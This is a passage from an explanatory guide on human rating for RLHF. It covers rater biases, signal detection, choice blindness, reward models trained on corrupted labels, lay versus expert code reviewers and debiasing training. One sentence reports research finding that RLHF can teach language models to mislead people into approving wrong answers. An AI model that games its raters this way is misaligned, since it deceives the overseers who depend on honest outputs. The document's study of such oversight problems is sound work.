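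Reversing the order of the two outputs measures the effect of position, another influence that raters may not notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Suppose an output wins 70% of its comparisons when it is on the left and 56% when it is on the right. The average, 63%, is the better estimate of how much raters like it, and position moves the result by seven points either way. Randomising the order balances this out over a large dataset, but if a pair is labelled only once, position still affects that label.

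### Missed flaws and false alarms

Reviewers can miss flawed answers or flag sound ones. If they become more willing to flag, they miss fewer flawed answers but flag more sound ones. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell good answers from bad.

The theory assumes that each answer makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Suspicion follows a bell curve for sound answers and another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale, for flawed ones. The reviewer flags every answer above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the centres. If H is the share of flawed answers that the reviewer flags and F the share of sound ones, then

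d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For a reviewer who flags 60% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. This gives a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51. The positive criterion means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

If half of the answers are flawed, all three reviewers below are right 75% of the time:

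| Reviewer | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Quick to flag | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this analysis to people who make decisions with AI support. Two designs can produce equal accuracy even when one shifts the user's threshold. Expertise in the subject did not prevent the shift.

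Low sensitivity (d′) and a badly placed threshold need different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation or training as reasons people miss cues. These problems mostly lower d′. A reviewer with good sensitivity but a badly placed threshold may only need clearer instructions about when to flag.

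The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, so it is not always neutral. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a criterion of 0.51 is best for the first reviewer in the table when about 31% of answers are flawed. If flaws are rarer, the reviewer should be even more reluctant to flag answers, unless missing a flaw does much more harm than a false alarm. Reviewers may also flag more readily when flaws are common, so a test batch with an unrealistic share of flaws can give misleading results (planting known flaws to keep reviewers alert is a separate use of the same items). The sign of c depends on which response a study counts. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting an AI's advice, so a negative c there means a tendency to accept it.

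The calculation becomes unreliable if the two curves differ in width. In the belief-bias experiment by Evans and colleagues, the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments give a d′ of 1.43 when the conclusion is unbelievable and 0.67 when it is believable. Dube and colleagues, who dispute that belief weakens reasoning, relied instead on confidence ratings, which show the trade-off between hits and false alarms at several thresholds rather than one. Asking raters for their confidence along with their verdict is therefore worth the small extra effort.

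Short tests are also imprecise. With 50 flawed and 50 sound answers, a d′ of 1.53 has a margin of error of about 0.6, which is too wide for comparing individual reviewers. Pooling results across raters gives a usable estimate for each type of error.

### When raters explain a choice they did not make

Known answers cover only a small part of the raters' work. A March 2026 experiment by Wu gives a reason to doubt that designers can check the rest by asking raters to explain their choices and treating a sensible explanation as a sign of a careful label.

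Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a page that usually showed only the answer they had chosen. On four of those ten, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps.

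Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found it at a similar rate. One of Wu's participants picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain Lucifer's title "morning star". The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Only 21% of the justifications were such clear cases, drawing on the answer that the page displayed. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests some memory of it, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. Some people may have noticed the swap without saying so, since nine participants who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

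The study is a small preprint, and ordinary rating systems do not swap answers. Professional platforms also often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. More importantly, failing to notice a swap does not show that the first choice was wrong. Someone can pick the better answer for a good reason, forget the details and trust what the page shows. Showing the same pair again would test whether the choice was stable, which Wu leaves to future work. Testing whether it was correct would require ground truth. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance, but those labels came from other raters who may have been wrong.

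The experiment does support the narrower but still useful conclusion that a fluent justification written after the choice is weak evidence of a sound label.

### How well a reward model hides bad labels

Wu tested whether a high rate of bad labels would show up in a reward model's accuracy. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 pairs from the same dataset, after swapping the winner and loser in a chosen share of them. The models used two designs, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

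Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The drop at 10% was small partly because new errors were nearly offset by new correct rankings. The model ranked 11% of the held-out pairs differently from one trained on the original labels.

The reward margin, the average score gap between preferred and rejected outputs, fell much faster. For the small model, it halved when Wu swapped about one-sixth of the labels, and for the larger model, when he swapped about one-third. A smaller margin need not change which output scores higher, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that random swaps will shrink score gaps without reversing them. If 90% of labels favour an output, swapping 16% of them at random leaves about 77% in its favour. The fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2, but the same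 output still scores higher. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, where training depends on the reward multiplied by the strength of optimisation, halving every gap has the same effect as halving that strength.

The effect depended heavily on which labels were swapped. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the widest margins or on those with the narrowest. Swapping the widest-margin pairs changed the small model's ranking of 23% of held-out pairs, while swapping the narrowest-margin pairs changed 40%. Swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, changed 44%.

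Shared human errors are also concentrated on particular items, so the targeted swaps resemble them more than the random swaps do. The match is imperfect because the items that mislead raters are not necessarily close pairs, and raters may strongly prefer the wrong answer.

Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 answers. The small models trained on half-swapped labels chose no better than chance, although the winners' scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. This rise is not evidence that the labels were good, because any scoring system would show it. The highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

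The held-out labels in this experiment had no added swaps. In a real project, the same raters usually label both the training and the held-out pairs, so held-out accuracy is as weak a test for shared errors as the split-data check described earlier. Testing the reward model on matched known-answer pairs avoids this problem. Without such a test, serious faults can last for months. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with a scoring bug that people found only by inspecting the data by hand. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Both of Wu's reward models were small by current standards, and the larger one was less affected by swaps, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

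### Removing inconsistent raters

Dropping raters who score repeated or similar items inconsistently can change the results considerably. Ghafouri and colleagues (April 2026) analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each scored 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave scores 13 points higher on average.

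The headline figure of 18.6% probably overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters, and 11% is probably a better estimate. In the simulation behind the figure, repeated panels of five raters voted on whether each of 150 prompts scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 prompts (11%), and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11. Only adding these two groups of reversals together gives a figure close to 18.6%. Li and colleagues also deliberately included many borderline prompts, on which reversals are more likely.

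"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's scores. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, and prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A careful rater who distinguishes a mild privacy question from a dangerous one would therefore look less consistent than someone who gave every privacy prompt a 90. Part of the 13-point difference may also come from how consistency was measured, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

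Prompts that make nearly the same request in different words give better evidence of unstable judgement. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request with different technical terms. Across three such pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to estimate a general rate. In PRISM, another dataset, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

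None of this shows that the raters who remained were right. If labels are supposed to represent the public, removing the more permissive raters also makes the sample less representative. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their finding that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predict inconsistency is more immediately useful, because it means a recruitment questionnaire cannot replace measuring raters' inconsistency directly.

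### Raters' working conditions

An error rate measured on rested volunteers may not hold for people at the end of a long shift reviewing distressing material. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (July 2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk first proposed a way to audit such effects. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that models then learn this style.

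Their calculation shows why a modest shift could matter. Suppose raters produce 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Labels that would otherwise split evenly between two answers then split 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting one, a score gap of 0.12. At an optimisation strength of 5, if the two answers were equally likely at first, the comforting one would end up at about 65% and the other at 35%.

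They also calculate how much information is lost when raters share conditions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent people. The inputs to both calculations are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for preference rating.

Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of the effect in preference raters. They have planned but not run a pilot study that would compare the emotional style of three versions of one public model on 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of style are reliable, but would not show what caused any difference. It also could not show that tired raters were responsible, because an AI model rated the newly generated comparisons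 used to train the public model. Testing their most direct prediction, that raters increasingly favour validating answers as their exposure to distressing content grows, would require records that companies keep private.

A company that runs its own rating project can record who made each label and when, how long the session lasted, and what share of the rater's recent items were distressing. If it places known-answer and repeated items at random points in each session, it can compare early and late errors without confusing fatigue with harder material. If errors change after exposure to distressing material, that would still not prove the exposure caused the change, because raters who handle such material may differ from the others. Randomly assigning rest breaks would be a fairer test, and would do less harm than randomly assigning people to more distressing work.

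## Choose between lay raters and expert programmers

Programmers might judge AI-written code better than lay raters because they are less prone to reasoning errors like those on the card task and the bat-and-ball problem, or because they know more about code. If they reason better in general, they should also be worth hiring to rate arguments, statistics and medical advice. Programmers who only know more about code may do no better than lay raters on other subjects, and a reasoning error could still mislead them when they read a program.

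### How programmers do on reasoning puzzles

Most of the evidence on reasoning errors comes from psychology students and people recruited online. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, argues in Shape of Code's *Human reasoning is generally not logic based* that nobody will know how far this evidence applies to professional developers until researchers test some. He notes that developers say they reason logically, but so does everyone else. In Shape of Code's *The impact of believability on reasoning performance*, he discusses an experiment on belief bias with 354 online participants. He expects developers to do better on average, because their job ought to favour people who reason well and gives them practice, but he has no data from developers.

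Some professional developers have taken the card task, though. Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010), in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, tested 60 employees of four companies and 28 graduate students of computer engineering. Everyone answered 22 written problems based on the card task, eight of them about software. To make the groups more comparable, the researchers compared the 43 employees and 13 students who had more work experience than the average student. These students did better than the employees on both the abstract and the software problems.

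Participants also had to discover a rule. The experimenter told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit it, and they proposed other triples and learned whether each one fit. Someone who suspects "numbers rising by two" learns little from trying 8, 10, 12, which would also fit many other rules. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because if it fits, the suspected rule is wrong. The rule was found by 27 of the 28 students and 29 of the 34 employees of the largest company, a gap small enough to be chance. The employees took the tests at work, and Calikli and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure of release deadlines may have affected them.

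In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, Calikli and Bener (2015) extended this work to 156 software engineers from companies in Turkey and Canada and to 18 PhD candidates. They combined 17 measures from the two kinds of task into one score, from 0 for ideal answers to 1 for the worst. Years of development experience and years of testing experience each explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. Developers, testers and analysts did not differ significantly in their scores.

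The PhD candidates did better than the engineers, although the difference explained only about 8% of the variation. (The paper reports 0.8437, but its sums of squares give 0.084.) Calikli and Bener credit the candidates' regular practice in abstract reasoning and testing hypotheses. People who were already good at such problems may also be more likely to start a PhD.

Neither study included people from outside software, so neither can show that programmers reason better than lay raters. Older experiments that Calikli and Bener review make that kind of comparison, with mixed results. One found that 48% of people with master's degrees solved the card task, and another found that fewer than 10% of doctoral scientists did. A third found that people in technical fields did much better than people in other fields, whatever their level of degree. Programmers may therefore have an advantage on abstract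 rules, but its size is uncertain.

Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026), in *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, gave 37 freelance programmers the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. The programmers averaged about 2.7 correct answers out of three, and 78% answered all three correctly, compared with 17% of participants in Frederick's original study.

The programmers may have had help from a chatbot. They took the test online in late 2023 or soon after, and when the researchers tried ChatGPT on this test and a similar one, it solved six of the seven questions. Rewording the questions made the answers harder to find with a search engine but would not have stopped a chatbot from solving them. Some programmers may also have seen the puzzles before. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, found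 that online volunteers who had seen at least one of the questions averaged 2.36, compared with 1.48 for those who had seen none. Screening raters with famous puzzles therefore partly measures whether they have seen the puzzles before.

Another recent comparison found no clear advantage for professionals over students. Hidellaarachchi, Baltes and Grundy (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Capability and Personality Influence Problem Solving in Coding Interview Puzzles?*, tested 40 software practitioners and 40 software engineering students. Participants had three minutes to judge as many statements as they could about the order of two letters, such as "A follows B". The practitioners were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students did better on nine interview-style problems, six about code and three about logic. Greater use of AI could explain some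 of the students' lead, since the nine problems had no time limit and the students took the test in early 2025, while the practitioners took it in 2024.

These studies give little reason to choose programmers for their general reasoning, and even less to prefer the most experienced ones. They also leave Jones's question about belief bias open, because none of them tested how developers judge arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

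### From puzzle scores to faulty code

In *Preliminary Analysis of the Effects of Confirmation Bias on Software Defect Density*, Calikli and Bener (2010) looked for a link between developers' performance on logic puzzles and defects in their code at a large telecommunications company. They grouped the files in one project by the set of developers who had worked on each, then calculated the share of files with defects in each of the 124 groups. Measures from the card and rule-discovery tasks explained 42% of the variation in that share between groups. They expected the same model to explain about 32% in new cases.

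That is a surprisingly strong relationship for a set of puzzles, but the same developers can belong to many of the 124 groups, so the groups are not independent. The difficulty of the files could also explain the link if managers gave certain developers the harder ones. Calikli and Bener themselves say that the scores are not direct indicators of defects.

Individual results from the same kind of test are less consistent. In the study by Calikli and colleagues, only five developers had usable defect records. The one who gave up on the rule-discovery task had defects in 86% of their files, far more than the others. But the two developers with the fewest defects scored lowest of the five on a measure of how well people test alternatives to their own guess, the opposite of the expected result. Five developers are too few to establish whether these tests predict defects.

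These studies concern the code that people write, whereas a rater judges code written by someone else. *Cognitive Reflection in Software Verification and Testing* (Buffardi, 2023) examines a task closer to a rater's job, in which 140 software engineering students inspected functions and decided whether each met its specification. Students who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test were more likely to reject the defective functions. In a second round with a different version of the test, scores had a correlation of 0.48 with recognising defects. Scores were unrelated to accepting the sound functions.

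This last result is important because students who merely distrusted everything would also have rejected more sound code. The reflective students seem to have been better at telling faulty code from sound code (higher sensitivity, in signal detection terms), and not just more willing to flag code. The study suggests that raters with the same technical background can differ in how well they find faults. It doesn't show that reflection caused the difference, since students who work hard at puzzles may also work hard at reading code.

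### Code that programmers misread

People who know a programming language can still misread it. In C, the line `x = y++` copies y into x and then adds one to y. If y starts at 5, x ends up as 5 and y as 6, but a reader can easily conclude that both are 6. A leading zero can also mislead readers, because C treats `013` as a base-eight number equal to eleven.

*Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (Gopstein et al., 2017) calls such patterns "atoms of confusion". The researchers asked 73 participants to work out what short pieces of code did. Some pieces contained a suspect pattern, and others were equivalent code without it. Participants misread the code with the patterns significantly more often. Another experiment, with 43 participants, measured how much it helped to remove the patterns from longer, confusing programs.

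The design resembles the matched known-answer pairs described earlier, and a designer can use it to find code that needs extra care. If two programs do the same thing but reviewers misread only one, the reviewers understand the logic and the notation caused the mistake. A designer can then rewrite the pattern before review, or run the line and show reviewers the result.

Security flaws can be harder to see because the code may do what it appears to do. For instance, a program might check that a file is safe and then open it. If an attacker can replace the file between those two steps, the check provides no protection, but a reviewer who follows only the normal case will find nothing wrong.

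Ivory and colleagues included a flaw of this type among the eight short Python programs they showed to the 37 freelancers. Six programs contained a security flaw and two did not. The participants thought the study was about understanding code in general, and they had to predict what each program would do with particular inputs. The odds of a correct answer were 0.28 times as high on the flawed programs. For example, if 80% of programmers predicted correctly for a program without a flaw, about 53% would do so for one with a flaw.

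The comparison includes only two sound programs, and they may happen to have been easy. Earlier experiments in Java and Python found the same pattern, which makes that explanation less likely. Among the 37 participants, neither programming experience nor knowledge of security predicted who would do well. But all of them had at least a year's experience with Python, so this result doesn't show that knowledge of code is useless. The sample was also too small to rule out a benefit from extra experience.

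Running the program can reveal a misreading, such as taking `013` for thirteen, but only if the reviewer chooses an input that exposes the fault. Calikli and Bener cite research by Teasley and colleagues in which testers were four times as likely to choose tests that would show the code working as tests that might break it. A reviewer who tries only safe files that stay in place won't learn what happens when an attacker swaps them.

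*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987) compared reading code with running it. Thirty-two professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in four small programs. The professionals found more faults by reading the code than by either of the two testing methods. The results for students were less clear, and in one group the methods did not differ. The readers worked systematically, determining what each small part did and building up to a description of the whole, which is a much more thorough way of reading than taking a quick look at a model's answer.

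A reviewer can read the code first and then run inputs that would break it if a suspicion were correct. Basili and Selby, like Buffardi, studied people who were trying to find faults, so this advice assumes that the rater has the time and instructions to look for them.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Developers often seem too willing to accept code from AI assistants. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 22 survey participants judged how often developers show various biases when they program with a language model. For eight categories of bias, more than half of the answers were "often" or "always".

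Both results concern trust and perception, and neither shows what share of faulty AI outputs developers catch. Developers trying to finish a task also have different incentives from raters paid to find faults. Over-trust during ordinary work is a good reason to test expert raters for the same tendency, but it isn't enough to estimate their error rate.

Overall accuracy would not be enough in such a test, because a reviewer could score well without reading the code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites one analysis in which 12.1% of AI-attributed Python files in public repositories contained at least one detectable weakness. A reviewer who approved all of those files unread would be right about 88% of the time, judged only on whether each file had a detectable weakness. In another analysis that the paper cites, 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security tests, so the same reviewer would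 be right only 55% of the time. Counting missed faults and false alarms separately would show in both cases that the reviewer had missed every fault.

Experts' accuracy can also depend heavily on the type of fault. In the programming test by Recchia and colleagues, experts did far worse on arguments that reached the right verdict about the code for the wrong reason. An expert who does well on the usual tests may therefore still be poor at judging a model's explanation of its own code. The results cover only flawed arguments, so they do not show how many sound ones the experts would have rejected.

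Training on human preferences can also change a model's outputs in ways that make people, including programmers, more likely to approve wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

To find out what expertise adds, a designer should give lay raters and programmers the same outputs, time and instructions. None of the programmer experiments described here made this comparison. Studies comparing novice and professional programmers show the effect of more experience, but even the novices could read code.

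The gap between lay raters and programmers probably depends on whether a fault shows up in use. Someone who can't program can open a web page that a model built and notice that the "submit" button does nothing, but has almost no chance of finding an unsafe database query in the code behind it. Lay raters may also notice some faults that programmers overlook, such as an error message that only a programmer could understand. A pilot could test these predictions by scoring visible and hidden faults separately.

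### Errors that expertise leaves in place

Experts make many biased decisions in their own field. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a field study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who recorded 2,084 actions by developers during their normal work and judged that 953 of them (46%) involved at least one bias. The developers spent about a third of their time undoing, redoing or discarding the results of biased actions.

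The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether developers are more biased than other people. A biased action can also turn out well. But the figures make it hard to argue that professional habits remove bias. Teasley and colleagues also found that experienced programmers and testers favoured confirming tests as much as novices did.

Overconfidence is another error that programmers still make. Ivory and colleagues asked participants how likely the average developer was to write software with each of five common security flaws and, later, how likely they were to do so themselves. The programmers averaged 126 on a scale where 100 means rating oneself the same as the average developer and higher scores mean more optimism. *Recognizing the Known Unknowns*, an earlier study by the same group (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2023), also found this optimism among developers. Some participants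 may have been more careful than average, but the group as a whole was too optimistic unless it was unusually skilled.

This optimism did not predict who solved the code puzzles, but confidence about a particular puzzle was somewhat more informative. In one analysis, each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.23. The effect was not significant when the researchers analysed confidence together with ratings of difficulty, effort and familiarity. A designer should ask experts how sure they are about each item rather than rely on their general opinion of their skill.

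Expertise can also make people slower to change their minds. Calikli and Bener cite a study in which experienced stock traders and analysts strongly resisted signals that conflicted with their beliefs. An expert reviewer could make a similar mistake by assuming that a familiar type of program works in the usual way. Lay raters would not make that assumption, but they might not understand the program at all.

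Anchoring, the pull of a first figure or solution on later judgement, could have a similar effect. A programmer who reads a model's code before thinking about the problem may check each line without asking whether the problem needed a different approach. This application of anchoring to code review is an inference. A designer could test it by having some reviewers outline their own solution before seeing the model's, then comparing the faults they find with those found by the other reviewers.

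Research on how to correct these biases has lagged behind research that identifies them. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) reviewed 65 studies of 37 biases and found methods for reducing only six.

### One expert or five lay raters

Suppose a designer can pay either one expert, who is right 75% of the time, or five lay raters, whose majority verdict is used. If each lay rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, so the expert is more accurate. But if each lay rater is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time, which is less accurate than using a single lay rater.

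A larger panel changes the comparison in only one of these cases:

| Each lay rater is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 68% | 75% | 85% |
| 45% of the time | 41% | 37% | 31% |

If each lay rater is right 60% of the time, a panel of eleven matches the expert and a panel of twenty-five does clearly better. The choice then depends mainly on cost, and a panel of eleven is cheaper if an expert's label costs more than eleven times as much as a lay rater's. A panel of five can match the expert if each member is right about 64% of the time, so slightly more accurate lay raters allow a much smaller panel. If lay raters are right only 45% of the time on some items, no panel is large enough, and the designer needs someone who is usually right on those items.

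Adding lay raters helps when each is right more than half the time on the item being rated. If lay raters are usually wrong about an item and experts are usually right, only expertise helps.

Average accuracy may not show whether pooling lay raters' votes will improve the labels. Suppose lay raters are right 90% of the time on half the items and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of five would be right on about 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, or 58% overall. Pooling would therefore make the labels slightly worse, although a calculation from the 60% average would predict an improvement to 68%. A designer should estimate accuracy separately for each kind of fault and send lay raters only the kinds they usually judge correctly.

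That estimate needs a reasonable amount of data. If 100 independent ratings give a result of 45%, the margin of error is about ten points, so the true rate could be above half. With 400 ratings, the margin is about five points. As with matched pairs, the ratings should cover several items.

The same rule applies to experts. If a confusing pattern leads 60% of programmers to the wrong verdict, a majority vote of three will be right only 35% of the time. Experts who average 75% accuracy could still be mostly wrong on many such items. A second expert is useful only if they are unlikely to share the first one's mistake.

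Hiring also takes care, because a job title or a long career is poor evidence of skill at reviewing. When Ivory and colleagues advertised for freelance programmers, they rejected 89 of the 126 applicants, for reasons that included too little relevant experience, suspected duplicate accounts and AI-generated answers to the screening questions. A short, supervised test with new examples of faulty and sound code would be better evidence of that skill than years of experience. It should include the kinds of fault the designer most wants the expert to catch.

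On some items, lay raters and experts will both be wrong more often than right, and collecting more labels from either group won't help. If a program's fault shows when it runs, the designer can test the program on inputs chosen to break it and use the result instead of a vote.

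## Train raters out of an error, and test whether it lasted

If most raters get an item wrong, training them may help where adding labels does not. Debiasing training is psychologists' term for instruction or practice meant to stop a known reasoning error. A designer who pays for it needs to know how much raters improve, how long the improvement lasts, and whether it transfers to kinds of problem they did not practise.

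Debiasing training produces modest gains on average. The University of Queensland announced in *Change my mind* (2025) that training can reverse biased thinking. The underlying meta-analysis, by Tangen, Saeri and colleagues, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. The average effect across 41 of them was 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39), which means that the average trained student resists bias better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. However, this average covers very different kinds of training, and some narrower experiments found much larger gains.

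### Explaining one problem

One quick method is to explain a problem to people just after they get it wrong. In *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021), 104 people answered the bat-and-ball question, and 21% got it right. Everyone then read a few sentences that gave the correct answer and showed why the tempting one fails. On the next problem, about a banana and an apple, 68% were right. The explanation contained no algebra and did not tell people that their answer was wrong, because the researchers did not want them to feel anxious or judged.

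This first test had no untrained group, but two later experiments did. In the second, 47 people tried three such problems and read an explanation after each, while 43 others tried the same problems without explanations. On new problems of the same kind, the trained group went from 15% correct to about 62%, and the untrained group from 6% to 12%. The trained group's gain is large enough to make pooling answers useful, since a majority vote of five would be right about 3% of the time before training and 72% after.

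Participants also had to give a first answer within eight seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses. The trained group's accuracy on these first answers still rose from 8% to 54%, and most people whose final answer was right had given the same answer at first. The training seems to have changed their first guesses, which is useful for raters who work too fast to check them. When Boissin and colleagues tested participants again two months later, the improvement in first guesses had lasted.

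In the second experiment, most of the trained participants who solved the last problem seem to have understood it, rather than just learning a shortcut such as halving whatever answer comes to mind. Of their 32 correct answers, 22 came with a correct justification. People were also not halving everything, because accuracy on easy versions, where the first answer that comes to mind is correct, averaged about 96% across the experiment.

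In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) used the same method on base-rate and conjunction problems and again found that training made people's intuitions more logical. However, a sizeable group stays biased after a single session, according to *Boosting debiasing*, which tested repeated training on all three kinds of problem.

### Teaching general rules

A designer can't explain every problem a rater will meet, so teaching a general rule would be more efficient. Whether this works seems to depend on the rule. Nisbett, Cheng and Holyoak studied "pragmatic reasoning schemas", sets of rules tied to a goal, such as checking whether someone has permission to do something. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, teaching people these schemas improved their reasoning both immediately and after a week or two, while teaching formal rules of logic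 did not help even immediately.

This fits the results on the card task, where people do far better when they are looking for a rule-breaker. A trainer could therefore tell reviewers to imagine that a model's claim is false and look for a case that would prove it false, instead of teaching them the logic of "if". Extending the result to reviewers is an inference, and the summary gives no effect sizes.

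Formal teaching worked better for statistics. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. After a brief session, people used statistical reasoning more often and more effectively. Fong and colleagues argue that people already have an intuitive version of this law, which teaching can improve. If so, rater training will work better when it builds on a rule raters already partly know than when it starts with an unfamiliar one.

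Years of study can have larger effects. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on statistical reasoning, reasoning about confounded variables (possible causes that change together) and reasoning about "if" statements. They found large effects of training in psychology and medicine. These fields give students regular practice with uncertain evidence about people, which may matter more than the number of years of study.

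Expertise may still not carry over to other problems. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which weather forecasters judged the chance of rain accurately but were overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers trained in logic judged similar moral dilemmas as inconsistently as academics without that training. Doctors were as easily swayed as patients by whether a treatment's results were given as survival rates or death rates.

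Bishop and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, a study of a semester-long course in which students also practised applying each rule in situations where they were likely to get it wrong. Compared with students in other philosophy classes, they showed less bias on every rule except the one against the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several heads a coin is due to land tails. The differences lasted up to 16 months and exceeded 0.8 standard deviations, which means the average trained student did better than about 79% of the comparison group. However, students who choose a critical thinking class may differ from those who choose another philosophy class. Few rating projects could provide a semester of training, but a shorter course could still include practice in recognising when a rule applies.

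### Practice with feedback

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single training session could reduce bias. They randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video about three biases or play an hour-long computer game about the same biases. In one game, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that tend to elicit the biases. After each level, players get an explanation of the biases, feedback on how biased their decisions were, and more practice. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two biases in judging oneself and other people. Another covered anchoring, projecting one's own views onto others, and judging probability by resemblance, which is the error in the Linda problem.

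Participants took tests before and immediately after training, then again eight weeks later in the first experiment and twelve weeks later in the second. These are the falls in overall bias from the first test:

| Training | Immediately | 8 weeks later | 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% | – |
| First video | 19% | 20% | – |
| Second game | 32% | – | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | – | 19% |

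Everyone in these experiments received some training, so there is no way to tell how much people would have improved just from taking similar tests three times. Repetition alone cannot explain why the first game worked better than its video, since both groups took the same tests. In the first experiment, 243 participants finished the laboratory session, but only 196 finished the follow-up.

The effect on one bias can fade more than the overall effect does. For confirmation bias, the first game's effect fell from 1.09 standard deviations immediately after training to 0.58 eight weeks later, and the video's fell from 0.38 to 0.26.

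The first experiment also measured transfer. It tested players on six types of confirmation-bias problem, only three of which the game taught. Eight weeks later, players had also improved on the three untaught types, by 0.65 standard deviations. This is good evidence of transfer between related puzzles, but the untaught problems were still written tests of the same bias.

Knowing about a bias did not guarantee avoiding it. Immediately after training in the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising the three biases and telling them apart, and those who had played the game scored 59. Yet the game players were less biased in their own answers. A designer who assesses rater training with a quiz about biases could therefore choose the less effective course.

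### When nothing reminds people of the training

People in a laboratory may reason carefully because they know what the researchers are testing. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to avoid this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). Business students at HEC Paris played the first game in a session they understood to be about managerial decision-making. They worked through a business case in a separate class with different teachers, and nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

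In the case, each student runs a car racing team and must decide whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and another shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Students must compare the two to see that failure is almost certain on a day as cold as race day. A student who wants to race and looks only at the first graph will find the evidence inconclusive.

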